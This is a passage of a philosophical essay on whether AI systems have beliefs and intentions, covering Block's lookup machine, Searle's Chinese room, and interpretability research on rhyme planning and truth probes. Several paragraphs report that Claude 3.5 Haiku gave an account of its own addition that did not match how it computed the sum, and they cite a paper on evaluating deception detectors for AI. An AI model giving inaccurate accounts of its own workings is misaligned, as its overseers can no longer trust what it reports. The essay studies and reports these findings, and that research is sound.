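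Dennett often connects this view with W. V. Quine's thesis that rival translations of a language can fit all the evidence. According to *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the connection is slight, and by drawing it Dennett needlessly makes opponents of everyone who disagrees with Quine.

An interpretationist can repair premise 2 with a fairly small change, by saying that a system definitely believes whatever all the equally good interpretations attribute to it. If they disagree about a belief, it is indeterminate whether the system has it. We could then say that the man in the bar definitely believed he had made a bet, and leave open what he believed about rabbits. Indeterminacy limits how many beliefs the argument can establish, but it doesn't make the argument fail.

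### A machine that looks up its replies

The best-known attack on premise 3 is a thought experiment about a machine that holds a perfectly sensible conversation. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block 1981) uses it to argue against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to think or reason at all, rather than cleverness.

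People can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team that writes down all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible. To give the replies a consistent personality, the team might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine stores all these conversations. When a tester types a remark, it finds the conversations that begin with that remark, picks one at random, and prints its second line. When the tester answers, it picks a conversation that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth, and so on.

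The machine will reply sensibly for the whole hour, whatever the tester types. We could predict its replies very well by asking what Aunt Bertha believes and wants. But it only matches lines of text and prints the next one, so Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good joke, the credit belongs to the team member who thought of it.

Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays each grandmaster's moves against the other, so he seems brilliant while contributing nothing. But Block thinks the machine's fundamental problem is that what goes on inside it is too simple, rather than that it copies. He would still consider it unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no team behind it.

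An obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Block takes from the psychologist George Miller an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

A smaller machine would store a branching tree, with a single reply to each thing the tester might say. Only the tester's 50 sentences would then multiply the possibilities, and with 10¹⁵ options for each sentence, the last level of the tree would need (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so storing one reply on every atom would cover the tester's fifth remark, which needs 10⁷⁵ replies, but not the sixth, which needs 10⁹⁰. The machine would run out of replies after about six minutes. Even if testers chose from only a thousand remarks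 at each turn, an hour would take 10¹⁵⁰ replies.

Block answers that the machine need only be logically possible. If belief or intelligence is just a capacity for certain behaviour, then anything with that capacity must have belief or intelligence, including machines that could never exist in our universe. Dennett, who responded to an early version of the paper at a conference in 1978, proposed adding the condition that an intelligent system must produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that adding this condition concedes the main point, because it concerns how the system works inside, not only what it does.

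Block is right about this, and premise 3 must be revised if we accept the verdict on the machine. But because the table would have to be so large, we can be sure that a real system that converses sensibly for hours on any subject isn't just looking up whole conversations. Dennett argues similarly that adding ten per cent to what a system can do tends to multiply its internal complexity, so a brain that does as much as ours must represent things in some compact and flexible way. Predicting a system very successfully therefore gives us some evidence about what is inside it, though many mechanisms remain possible.

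Block also imagines a machine that avoids the explosion. It starts with the position and velocity of every particle in your body and calculates how they will move to work out what you would type. Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, but admits that the argument for this is incomplete. It is harder to be sure about this machine than about the lookup table, because its calculations would have to reproduce everything that happens in your brain when you think.

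### A body controlled from Mars

In 1983, Christopher Peacocke described a Martian marionette, a human body with no brain that a computer on Mars controls by radio. The computer uses a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do given each possible past and present stimulation. The body behaves exactly as a person would, but Peacocke concluded that it has no beliefs or desires.

This case is meant to show that a system has beliefs only if its behaviour has the right causes. But we might be reluctant to call the body a believer for several reasons, and they don't all matter equally. Byrne suggests leaving out the scheming Martians, shrinking the computer to the size of a brain, and putting it in the skull. This seems to make no difference to whether the body has a mind, so remote control can't have been the problem. Similarly, if a surgeon kept your living brain in a laboratory and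 connected it to your body by radio, you would presumably go on having beliefs.

The body that remains acts by looking things up in a list, which makes it very similar to Block's machine. Byrne still finds Peacocke's verdict debatable. He also thinks there are no convincing counterexamples to a weaker form of interpretationism, which holds that anything an ideal interpreter would judge to be a thinking being is one. People who share Block's reaction to the lookup table will disagree, and it is hard to see how to persuade someone who doesn't share it.

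### The Chinese room

John Searle's objection applies to every computer program, however sophisticated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle tests a theory of mind by imagining what it would be like to do what the theory says is enough for understanding. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching some symbols with others. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he returns answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand the questions or his answers.

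Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself to give a system intentionality. He thinks human intentionality comes from causal features of the brain, and that a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's to have it. He still accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines.

Many critics reply that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of the system. He may not understand Chinese, but perhaps the whole room does, just as a person can understand Chinese although no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand. The critics can reply that the memorised program would be a second system inside him, with an understanding that he doesn't share.

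Our intuitions about such cases are easy to influence. Block reports an example from William Lycan, who asks you to imagine being the size of a molecule and standing inside someone's brain. You would see only molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that this had anything to do with experience, even though the brain belongs to a conscious person. The man in the room has a similarly close view of a process, so his failure to find understanding there is weak evidence that none exists.

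Block and Searle both reject premise 3, but they disagree about what it leaves out. Block thinks that some systems that only manipulate symbols could be intelligent, if their internal states were related in the right way. A better program could therefore satisfy Block but not Searle.

### Borrowed meaning

Searle also distinguishes between original and derived intentionality. A road sign is about a bend in the road only because people use it to warn drivers. Searle thinks human thoughts don't get their meaning from anyone else. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, then predicting a machine well by treating it as a believer would show only that its makers had given it useful states that we can interpret.

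In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) explains the appeal of the view that a machine's states are about things only because people built the machine for their own use. An encyclopedia contains information only because people wrote it to be used. If we put it on a computer that answers typed questions, naive users may think they are talking to someone, but it is still a tool. A chess computer has states that are about the positions on the board, and we could say that it is a tool too.

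Dennett's own example is a vending machine that accepts American quarters. When someone puts a quarter in, the machine goes into a state that we can label "quarter here". If a metal slug puts it into the same state, this counts as a mistake only because the machine's owners want quarters. Suppose the machine is then moved to Panama, where a standard vending machine can't distinguish some quarter-balboa coins from quarters. If a drinks company chose it because it accepts these coins, the same state now means "quarter-balboa here", and an American quarter counts as a slug, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Like Ruth Millikan, Dennett thinks the meaning depends on what the machine was selected to do.

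Searle and Jerry Fodor could agree with Dennett about the vending machine, but they disagree with him about people. Suppose someone secretly moves Jones to a planet with animals that look just like horses but belong to a different species. When he sees one, does he wrongly believe it is a horse, or correctly believe it is one of the local animals? Fodor and Searle think Jones's mental state has a definite meaning, whether or not anyone can discover it. Dennett thinks we should interpret Jones by the same practical rules we use for the vending machine, and that there may be no deeper fact about what he believes.

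To support this, he asks us to imagine wanting to live in the twenty-fifth century. You could have your body frozen in a capsule until 2401, but the capsule will need energy and protection for over 400 years. So you build a robot to carry it. The robot must find fuel and avoid danger in situations you can't foresee, and its goals all derive from yours. But evolution made us in much the same way, as survival machines for our genes. If the robot's intentionality is merely derived because it was built to serve someone else, then our intentionality is merely derived too.

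One difficulty is that a road sign gets its meaning from people who have thoughts, whereas genes have no thoughts from which we could get ours. If all intentionality were derived as a sign's is, there would be no source to derive it from. Dennett therefore needs to say that selection can create meaning without a mind. Someone who accepts that has abandoned the idea that meaning must come from a thinker, and might as well say that evolution gave us original intentionality.

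Even so, his reply weakens the objection to machines by showing that we can't dismiss a machine's beliefs just because the machine was made for a purpose. Our own capacities also have a history that explains what they are for. But the reply doesn't show that any particular machine has beliefs. A vending machine and a person may both get their intentionality from selection and still differ enormously in what they can think about.

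### What representationalists want to find inside

Representationalists think that a believer needs an internal state that carries the content of the belief and helps to cause behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote a 2011 estimate that probably most contemporary philosophers of mind hold some version of this view. In Fodor's version, people think in a language of thought. Someone who believes the milk is in the fridge has an inner sentence with parts that stand for the milk and the fridge, and the brain draws inferences by processing such sentences according to their structure. *Three Views of Language* describes the inner sentences in this kind of theory as having their meaning independently of any public language.

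Aunt Bertha helps show why the inner state matters. Suppose she believes she was born in Leeds. This belief affects what she says about her childhood, which football team she supports, and how she fills in forms. If she found out she was born in York, all of these would change together. In Block's machine, each conversation that mentions Leeds is a separate entry. If someone altered one entry, the machine would say "York" in that conversation and "Leeds" in all the others. The machine has no single state that these replies depend on, so a representationalist could not identify anything in it as her belief.

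To be a belief, a state must also play the right causal role. A sentence about Leeds that sat in the machine's memory without ever affecting its replies wouldn't be a belief. Philosophers disagree about how to define the right role. *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, for instance, argues that identifying beliefs only by their causes and effects inside the head doesn't capture the ordinary notion of belief.

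In 1981 Dennett thought that some version of the language of thought, the hypothesis that brains contain sentence-like representations, would probably turn out to be right, since nobody had imagined a plausible alternative in any detail. But he considered it a scientific hypothesis about how the brain makes people predictable, and thought that people would still have beliefs if it were false. He warned that language makes beliefs and desires seem more like sentences than they are. A customer who asks for baked beans doesn't want any particular number, and would be surprised if the waiter asked how many. If speaking forces us to be more exact than our thoughts are, the sentences we use to report beliefs may be a poor guide to what is in our heads.

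Representationalism doesn't necessarily exclude machines. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a simulated town from 2023 inhabited by language agents, which combine a language model with software for storing observations and making plans. One agent's file contained the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The software used this goal to plan the agent's actions, and the agent invited everyone in town and asked what they would like to do at the party. The stored sentence looks like an inner state with a content, and it helped to cause the behaviour. A critic can still object that the sentence was about a party only because English speakers wrote it and read it that way, which brings back the dispute over derived intentionality.

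Others think that being predictable as a believer is not enough. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that being a believer includes being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so a system with all the right behaviour and no experiences would be a borderline case. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if advanced aliens visited us, we could plausibly know they had beliefs while being unsure whether they were conscious.

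### The charge of crediting machines with too much

DeVita (2026) argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism attributes too many mental states to artificial systems. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner by saying it wants to check the flat for dust, but DeVita thinks this doesn't describe what is really going on. Words such as "believe" and "want" have long referred to states of living creatures with brains. If we use them for a language model, people may conclude that it has the same kinds of states. DeVita mentions several lawsuits over users who trusted AI systems and died by suicide.

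DeVita proposes describing these systems in neutral terms. One kind of state, which resembles knowledge, connects a query to stored information and then to an output. A second kind, which resembles belief, adds an estimate of certainty between 0 and 1. A third, which resembles desire, ranks possible outputs by how well they serve a goal.

The worry about misleading people is reasonable, and it would remain even if interpretationism were true. It gives us a reason to choose our words carefully, but it doesn't show that the machines lack beliefs. To show that, DeVita relies on the claim that they lack the internal organisation behind human psychology. An interpretationist will reply that belief doesn't require any particular organisation, so the charge of attributing too much assumes that premise 3 is false. Block agrees that premise 3 is false, but would still want to know which differences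 matter. He imagines Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films but process information very differently, and thinks that denying their intelligence just because of this difference would be chauvinism.

### Adding conditions

Some philosophers keep the general idea of interpretationism but try to exclude the strange cases. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report William Child's 1994 distinction between pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as having certain beliefs is enough for having them, and supplemented interpretationism, on which certain background conditions must also hold. One such condition is Dennett's requirement that the intentional stance explain a system better than its physics or design does, which excludes the thermometer.

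We could add that the system mustn't work by looking up whole conversations. This condition excludes Aunt Bertha's machine and Peacocke's marionette, and it may well be true. But, as Block complained about Dennett's condition on search, someone may invent another strange machine, which will need another condition. A general account of what the excluded machines lack would be better. However, if what they lack is internal states that carry content and guide behaviour, supplemented interpretationism would be hard to distinguish from representationalism.

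Child also distinguishes the claim that having beliefs consists in being interpretable from the weaker claim that the two always go together. Byrne points out that interpretationism, in its stronger form, assumes that somebody already has beliefs, because an interpreter attributes beliefs to others by forming beliefs about them. It could still be a correct guide to who has which beliefs, but it can't explain from scratch how anything comes to have them.

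### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers (2025) uses the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief if interpreting it as having the corresponding belief makes sense of its behaviour and helps to predict it in a wide range of cases. Quasi-desires work in the same way. Interpretationists would say that this is what belief is, but Chalmers only stipulates it as the meaning of a new word, so we can use the term without settling whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

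Premises 1 and 2 are now enough to establish that a system has quasi-beliefs, without premise 3. A chess computer can quasi-believe that its rook is in danger, which explains why it moves the rook, and even Searle could accept this. The term doesn't imply that the computer lacks real beliefs, since people also have quasi-beliefs by the same definition. In May 2026, Chalmers described language models as "at least quasi-agents".

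Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person it is talking to, although the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like one of degree. ELIZA probably doesn't meet the definition very well. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it picked out the word "father" and asked what else came to mind about him. Something that wanted to know more would use the answer, but ELIZA did little more than look for the next keyword. Block notes that people who deliberately explored what it could do were rarely fooled for long. Still, the definition doesn't specify how wide the range of cases must be, so it is vague in the same way as premise 1.

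Block's Aunt Bertha machine is a harder case, since it meets the definition as well as any person could. It has thousands of quasi-beliefs, yet Block holds that it doesn't think at all. DeVita makes a related complaint that explanations in terms of quasi-states are hollow, because they could miss whatever rich states a system really has. This is true, but the term is meant to summarise behaviour, and researchers who use it can still study a system's internal states.

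Congdon also argues that we will eventually have to decide whether a language model's quasi-beliefs are actual beliefs. The answer may never matter for predicting a system, but it matters for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main question, which is whether some artificial systems have wellbeing. On one theory of wellbeing, someone's life goes better when their desires are satisfied. If language agents have desires, we may be able to benefit or harm them. If they have only quasi-desires, the theory doesn't tell us whether satisfying these benefits them, and we have to ask again what a real desire requires.

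The parties divide over premise 3. Dennett accepts it, while Block, Searle and the representationalists reject it because they think belief or understanding also depends on what produces the behaviour. Chalmers's term lets people work together without taking a side.

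## Whether language models are like the heap-building robots

Block and Searle want to know what produces a system's behaviour before they credit it with a mind. Described briefly, a language model sounds a lot like a Didabot. The robot leaves cubes in heaps by turning away from whatever sets off its sensors, and the model produces essays and apologies by repeatedly adding a likely next token. If the robot doesn't intend its heaps, it seems the model doesn't intend its essays either.

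The argument has three premises:

1. The Didabot's rule is about obstacles and doesn't refer to heaps.
2. A system that only follows a rule of this kind doesn't intend the organised result.
3. A language model only follows a rule of this kind, because all it does is add likely next tokens.

Therefore, the language model doesn't intend the answers it gives.

The argument depends heavily on the word "only". Neurons fire according to rules that don't refer to tea, yet people intend to make tea. So a low-level rule that doesn't refer to the result excludes intention only if nothing else in the system concerns the result. We can be sure of this for the Didabot, because its network is tiny and its designers built all of it. Nobody designed the inside of a language model, so premise 3 needs evidence.

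### The case for the analogy

Wallis accepts something close to premise 3 but applies it to people as well. He starts with a recorded conversation in which a child says "I'm hungry" and his mother asks whether he has done his geography homework. She tests him on the capitals of Brazil and Venezuela and eventually offers him cereal. She doesn't talk about food for most of the conversation, yet any English speaker can follow what is going on.

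A common explanation is that we work out what the mother and child believe and want. Wallis thinks we only need to recognise two familiar routines, getting fed and checking homework, which he calls practices. Each has a beginning, a middle and an end, so anyone who has seen it before can predict what comes next. He proposes that most writing describes practices, and that a language model generalises from many of these descriptions. When the prompt is "I'm hungry", the model selects the practice of a mother feeding a child and rewrites it to fit. If the prompt also says that the child likes cereal, the mother will probably offer cereal, although the model hasn't reasoned from cereal to food to hunger.

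This would explain how a model can seem to read minds without having any intentions. But Wallis reports no experiments on a model, and "selects a practice and rewrites it" describes the output but not how the network produces it. He also leaves some room for intention in people. When the mother brings up homework, the child has to decide whether to go along with it or keep asking for food, and Wallis thinks this decision involves purposive action. Someone who accepts his account could still ask whether anything inside a language model makes a similar choice.

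Shanahan (2022) argues more carefully, in *Talking About Large Language Models*, that when we type "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and a model adds "Neil Armstrong", we have in an important sense asked only which words are likely to come next in human writing. The same is true when a model completes a sentence about Frodo Baggins with "the Shire". The task of predicting words doesn't distinguish between a fact about the Moon and a fact about a novel.

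Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing where Burundi is. Shanahan compares it to knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle". This is only knowledge of which word comes next, because "Twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state a fact.

Shanahan then compares a man called Bob with BOT, a simple question-answering program built around a language model. When Alice asks Bob what country is south of Rwanda, he understands that a person is asking, has some idea of what she already knows, and answers to tell her something. BOT's developers have put a hidden script of a user talking to a clever and knowledgeable AI before Alice's question, and the model continues the script. Bob can also look at a map and find out that he was wrong. Shanahan holds that something counts as a belief about the world only if the believer can revise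 it in light of evidence from the world.

Posttraining makes little difference to this argument. Suppose raters have taught a model to be politically neutral, and we ask it to complete "Boris Frump is a", where Frump is an imaginary politician people either love or hate. The model may now add "well-known politician" instead of praise or an insult. Shanahan thinks we are still asking which words are likely to come next, but now they must also be words the raters would approve of.

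Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that the earlier paper was about when it is appropriate to use the word "belief". He rejects some readers' interpretation that language models can't have beliefs because they just predict tokens. We learn the word "belief" in situations where, for example, someone asks whether a pot is full of water, and a person goes to look and reports back. A bare language model does nothing until someone builds a system around it. A chatbot can talk but can't go and look at the pot. Systems that take in images, run code or control a robot come closer to the original situation, so we gradually need less caution in applying the word to them.

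This is a reasonable argument about the simple chatbots of 2022, but it becomes weaker as developers add cameras and tools. It also doesn't support premise 3, because if adding tokens by a rule were enough to exclude belief, adding a camera wouldn't make belief possible.

### What training selects for

Premise 3 rests on the redescription fallacy. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting the next token. We can't tell from this what procedure the trained network uses to make its predictions, just as we couldn't tell how Gauci's robots drive by looking at the score used to select them.

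In an experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found that they could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered this activity to "flip" a piece, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. So training the network to predict the next move had given it something like a record of the board. Later research suggests that it keeps this record using many separate rules of thumb, some of which conflict. There is no evidence that it tries out future moves to find a way to win, so the experiment supports the claim that the network represents the board, but not that it plans.

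The argument from analogy also compares language models with the wrong robots. The Didabots got their avoidance rule for reasons that had nothing to do with heaps. But developers train language models on organised text and then reward the answers that people prefer, so the weights are what they are partly because they produced good answers. In this respect the models resemble Gauci's robots, and producing organised text is one of their functions. Millière and Buckner also report an argument that posttraining can give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world, because raters reward factual accuracy and not just plausible wording. None of this is enough for intention, since Gauci's robots have a function too.

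Another difference is that a model rereads its own text before adding each token, although the robots also respond to their earlier work. An essay could grow by the same kind of stigmergy, with each sentence prompting the next and nothing guiding the whole. However, a Didabot senses only what is close to it, while a model's input includes the entire conversation. If paragraph six drifts away from the user's question, the question is still in the input and can influence paragraph seven.

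A model that runs as an agent also receives the results of its actions. If a program it writes crashes, the error message enters its context and can affect the next attempt. The agent can run a test and stop when the program passes, whereas Beckers's robots couldn't detect that they had finished. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) think that simple next-word predictors might have no goals or intentions of their own, but that an agent may well work in a setting that requires goals, such as helping a user write successful code.

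### A rhyme chosen before the line

An agent that corrects its mistakes may only be reacting to one error message after another. To show that a model is aiming at a result, it would help to find something inside the model that represents the result in advance and influences the steps towards it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a small example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company released in October 2024. They asked it to continue a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A writer could improvise a sensible sentence and look for a rhyme on reaching the last word, or choose the rhyme first and write towards it. The researchers had guessed that the model improvised.

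Individual units in a network usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes their activity hard to understand. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained an easier-to-interpret substitute for part of the model, with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can recognise. The researchers traced how features activated one another, then checked their conclusions by strengthening or weakening features in the original model.

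For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and features for Texas are active as it does so. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This suggests that the model first identified the state and then its capital.

In the couplet, the researchers traced "rabbit" to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" had activated features for two candidate rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, the line ended in "jaguar" when the researchers suppressed the rhyming feature, and in "habit" when they suppressed only the feature for "rabbit".

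The researchers also weakened the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem, at one position at a time. This affected the last word only at the line break.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which sets up a comparison with a hungry animal. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit". This is the strongest evidence against pure improvisation, because we wouldn't expect a model that only improvised to lead up to a word it hadn't yet chosen.

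When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The published examples mostly make sense but no longer rhyme. For instance, after a first line ending in "light", the model wrote about the path of a lone white rabbit.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either their method missed such features in the other poems or the model sometimes improvises. They got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successful cases. Their readable substitute is also an imperfect copy of the model. These limitations are good reasons to doubt that the model always plans its rhymes, but weaker reasons to doubt that it planned this one, because the interventions changed what the original model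 wrote.

### Looking for plans in other models

Several groups looked for the same thing in other models in 2026, with mixed results. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a plan. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require the model to have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word (their "forward planning"). The representation must also cause the model to write a context that suits the word (their "backward planning").

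They illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". But it would probably write "is" with or without the representation, so it hasn't arranged the sentence to lead up to "Austin".

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", a model has to factor in "accountant" before writing it. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

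When researchers turned off the features for the planned word, the models did worse on sentences that needed "an". When they made these features five times as active in cases a model had got wrong, the model did much better. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

Hanna and Ameisen reply to the possible objection that "an accountant" is a stock phrase that the model treats as a single long word. They note that the models also choose between "is" and "are" in sentences about how many dogs are left, and "is 1" is not a stock phrase.

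Rhyming was harder for these models. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines, and the larger ones completed more than half of the couplets with a rhyme. They often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting evidence of planning across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and mechanisms that resemble the one in Haiku. The studies may disagree partly because they looked for different things. *What's the plan?* counts a representation of the rhyme family as planning, but a model that prepares for any word rhyming with "it" has planned less than one that prepares for "rabbit".

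In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the experiment on where to intervene, using four small open models. Injecting a rhyme word had its effect at a single position, but that position was almost always the last token before the rhyme. The effect was large enough to change the text in only two of the seven combinations of model and features. Jacopin then injected the word at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In 703 of 720 samples, the injected word became the first word of the line, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same.

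Jacopin had to choose those features by which words they make a model produce, and a plan could be stored in features of another kind. He therefore also replaced all of the model's activity at the line break with activity from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he replaced nothing. He concludes that Haiku's planning site doesn't carry over to models this small, but he doesn't take this to refute the original result.

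Other researchers describe their findings in cautious terms. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls a representation "planning-compatible" if a probe can predict the coming rhyme from it much better than from the activity at other positions. This shows where the information is concentrated but not that the model uses it. According to *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), a search for similar features related to computer code and cooking found none that researchers could use to locate a plan. The models may still plan in those areas in a way this method can't detect.

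Most of the evidence that language models plan within a single pass through the network involves rhymes and choices such as "a" or "an", where the plan reaches only a few words ahead. The open models in these studies are much smaller than the ones people now use as agents. Since Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with model size, we can infer little about the largest models from failures in small ones.

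### Is a planned rhyme an intention?

An intention in Bratman's sense does more than precede an action. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe how Williams compared the features found in such experiments with five marks of intention. An intention functions to make the world fit its content. It can concern something distant in time and can be abstract, so that more than one action would fulfil it. It also involves commitment and fits into a wider set of plans.

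Williams thinks the features plausibly have the first three marks. For example, they can concern text at least ten tokens ahead. Commitment is more doubtful, because a model that is going to end a line with "hat" often writes words that would also suit "cat". Rejected options seem to keep influencing the line.

Friedman and Duede reply that people, too, often carry out a plan in a way that leaves a fallback open. That is fair, and "habit" may have been Haiku's fallback for "rabbit". But someone with a fallback has also settled on a main plan and tries to keep it consistent with their other aims. When Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" after a line ending in "light", the model gave up the rhyme. The injection may have been too strong to resist, so this isn't good evidence that the model lacks commitment, but it isn't evidence of commitment either.

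Representing a word is also different from intending to write it. Hanna and Ameisen note that planning features appear to represent the word in general, not specifically as something planned. When you read "rabbit" and when you decide to write it, you have different attitudes to the same content. If a model uses the same feature for reading a word and planning it, the difference must lie in where the feature is active and what it does there.

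The table lists the main differences between a language model and a Didabot, with the tests of intention for which each one matters.

| Difference from a Didabot | Tests for which it matters |
|---|---|
| Training selected the model's weights for producing organised text | Millikan; Kenton and colleagues, if training counts as part of the system |
| A representation of a later word can shape the words before it | Davidson; Bratman |
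| An agent receives the results of its actions | Bratman; Ward and colleagues |
| The model can answer the question "Why?" | Anscombe |

Language models can differ from the heap-building robots in ways that matter to an account of intention and still not meet its requirements. Davidson's account requires a desire and a belief, and a "rabbit" feature on its own is neither. An agent that keeps trying until its tests pass does one of the things that Bratman expects of someone with an intention, which no heap-building robot does. But developers usually give agents their goals. Millière and Buckner report Patrick Butlin's view that many such systems are agents because they have learned to choose actions that help achieve a goal. In his view, they still lack desires in a fuller sense because they haven't acquired a coherent set of goals of their own.

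A language model will give a reason for almost anything, but Lindsey and colleagues show why we should be careful about relying on these answers in Anscombe's test. Haiku added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as children learn at school. Anscombe doesn't require people to know what their neurons do when they add, but a person who says "I carried the 1" usually did carry it. The model had apparently learned to add and to explain addition separately.

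### What would count as a belief inside a model

On Davidson's account, an intention requires a belief, and representationalists expect to find that belief inside the system. Researchers look for beliefs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. They give a language model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", record the activity in one layer, and label each recording true or false to match its sentence. They then train the probe to predict the labels from the recordings. The probe receives only the recordings, so if it can label new ones correctly, the layer must contain information about which sentences are true, or about something that usually correlates with truth.

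A successful probe is not enough to show that the model has beliefs. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards that an internal state should meet before we call it a belief:

- Accuracy means that the state should track the truth, at least on matters where we would expect the system to be right.
- Coherence means that the states should fit together, so a model that represents a sentence as true should represent its negation as false.
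- Uniformity means that the same way of reading the state should work in different domains, such as geography and chemistry.
- Use means that the model should rely on the state in producing its output.

Some popular probes failed on coherence. Levinstein and Herrmann took probes that worked well on a set of statements and tested them on the statements' negations. According to Millière and Buckner, the probes did worse than chance. A probe that had learned nothing relevant would have got about half of the negations right. But a probe might have learned to recognise simple, positive sentences of the kind found on Wikipedia, or some other property that a statement largely shares with its negation. It would then tend to give both the same label, and so get the negation wrong whenever it got the original right.

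Later probes have worked better. Friedman and Duede report that Marks and Tegmark found a consistent difference between true and false statements in the activity of sufficiently large models. The difference carried over from one set of statements to another, and changing the activity could make a model treat a false statement as true. Bürger and colleagues found two such differences, a general one and one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could easily fail to separate the two, which would help explain why earlier probes failed.

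Friedman and Duede take these results to support accuracy and uniformity, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence on use unclear. Researchers can test use by altering the state and checking whether the output changes as we would expect from the state's content. For example, a model normally continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Millière and Buckner report that models make more errors in verb agreement when researchers erase the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, so the models use that information.

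Models don't always use what they represent. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studied messages whose point differs from their literal content. Six models from four families represented the sender's purpose even when the message didn't state it, but they varied in whether they acted on it. A probe that found this purpose in a model's activity would therefore be a poor guide to the model's reply.

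Even a state that met all four standards might not be a belief. It might track expert consensus rather than truth, and the two nearly always coincide in the sentences researchers use. Or the model might accept the statement without believing it. A lawyer can accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial, and reason and act accordingly, while privately doubting it. Friedman and Duede point out that acceptance, like belief, can guide behaviour, occur in many domains and be fairly coherent. But acceptance varies with the practical situation, while belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across situations.

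This distinction is especially hard to draw for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a model's beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model represents dragons as real after reading the start of a fairy tale, it may believe in dragons, accept them for the sake of the story, or only represent what is true in the story. A probe that outputs "true" in all three cases can't distinguish between them.

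We can't measure how strongly a model believes something from its token probabilities either. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of France and it gives "Paris" a probability of 60%. Most of the other 40% may go to "The", as the start of "The capital of France is Paris". The 60% is then the probability that the answer starts with "Paris", and the model's confidence that Paris is the capital could be much higher. Keeling and Street make this general point, and Millière and Buckner call the gap between token probabilities and degrees of belief a "bridging problem".

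### Whether a mechanism leaves room for beliefs

If researchers could explain mechanistically how a model produced a particular answer, it might seem that we would no longer need to say that the model believed or wanted anything. Similarly, the Didabot's avoidance rule explained its heaps, so there was no need to suppose that it wanted to make them.

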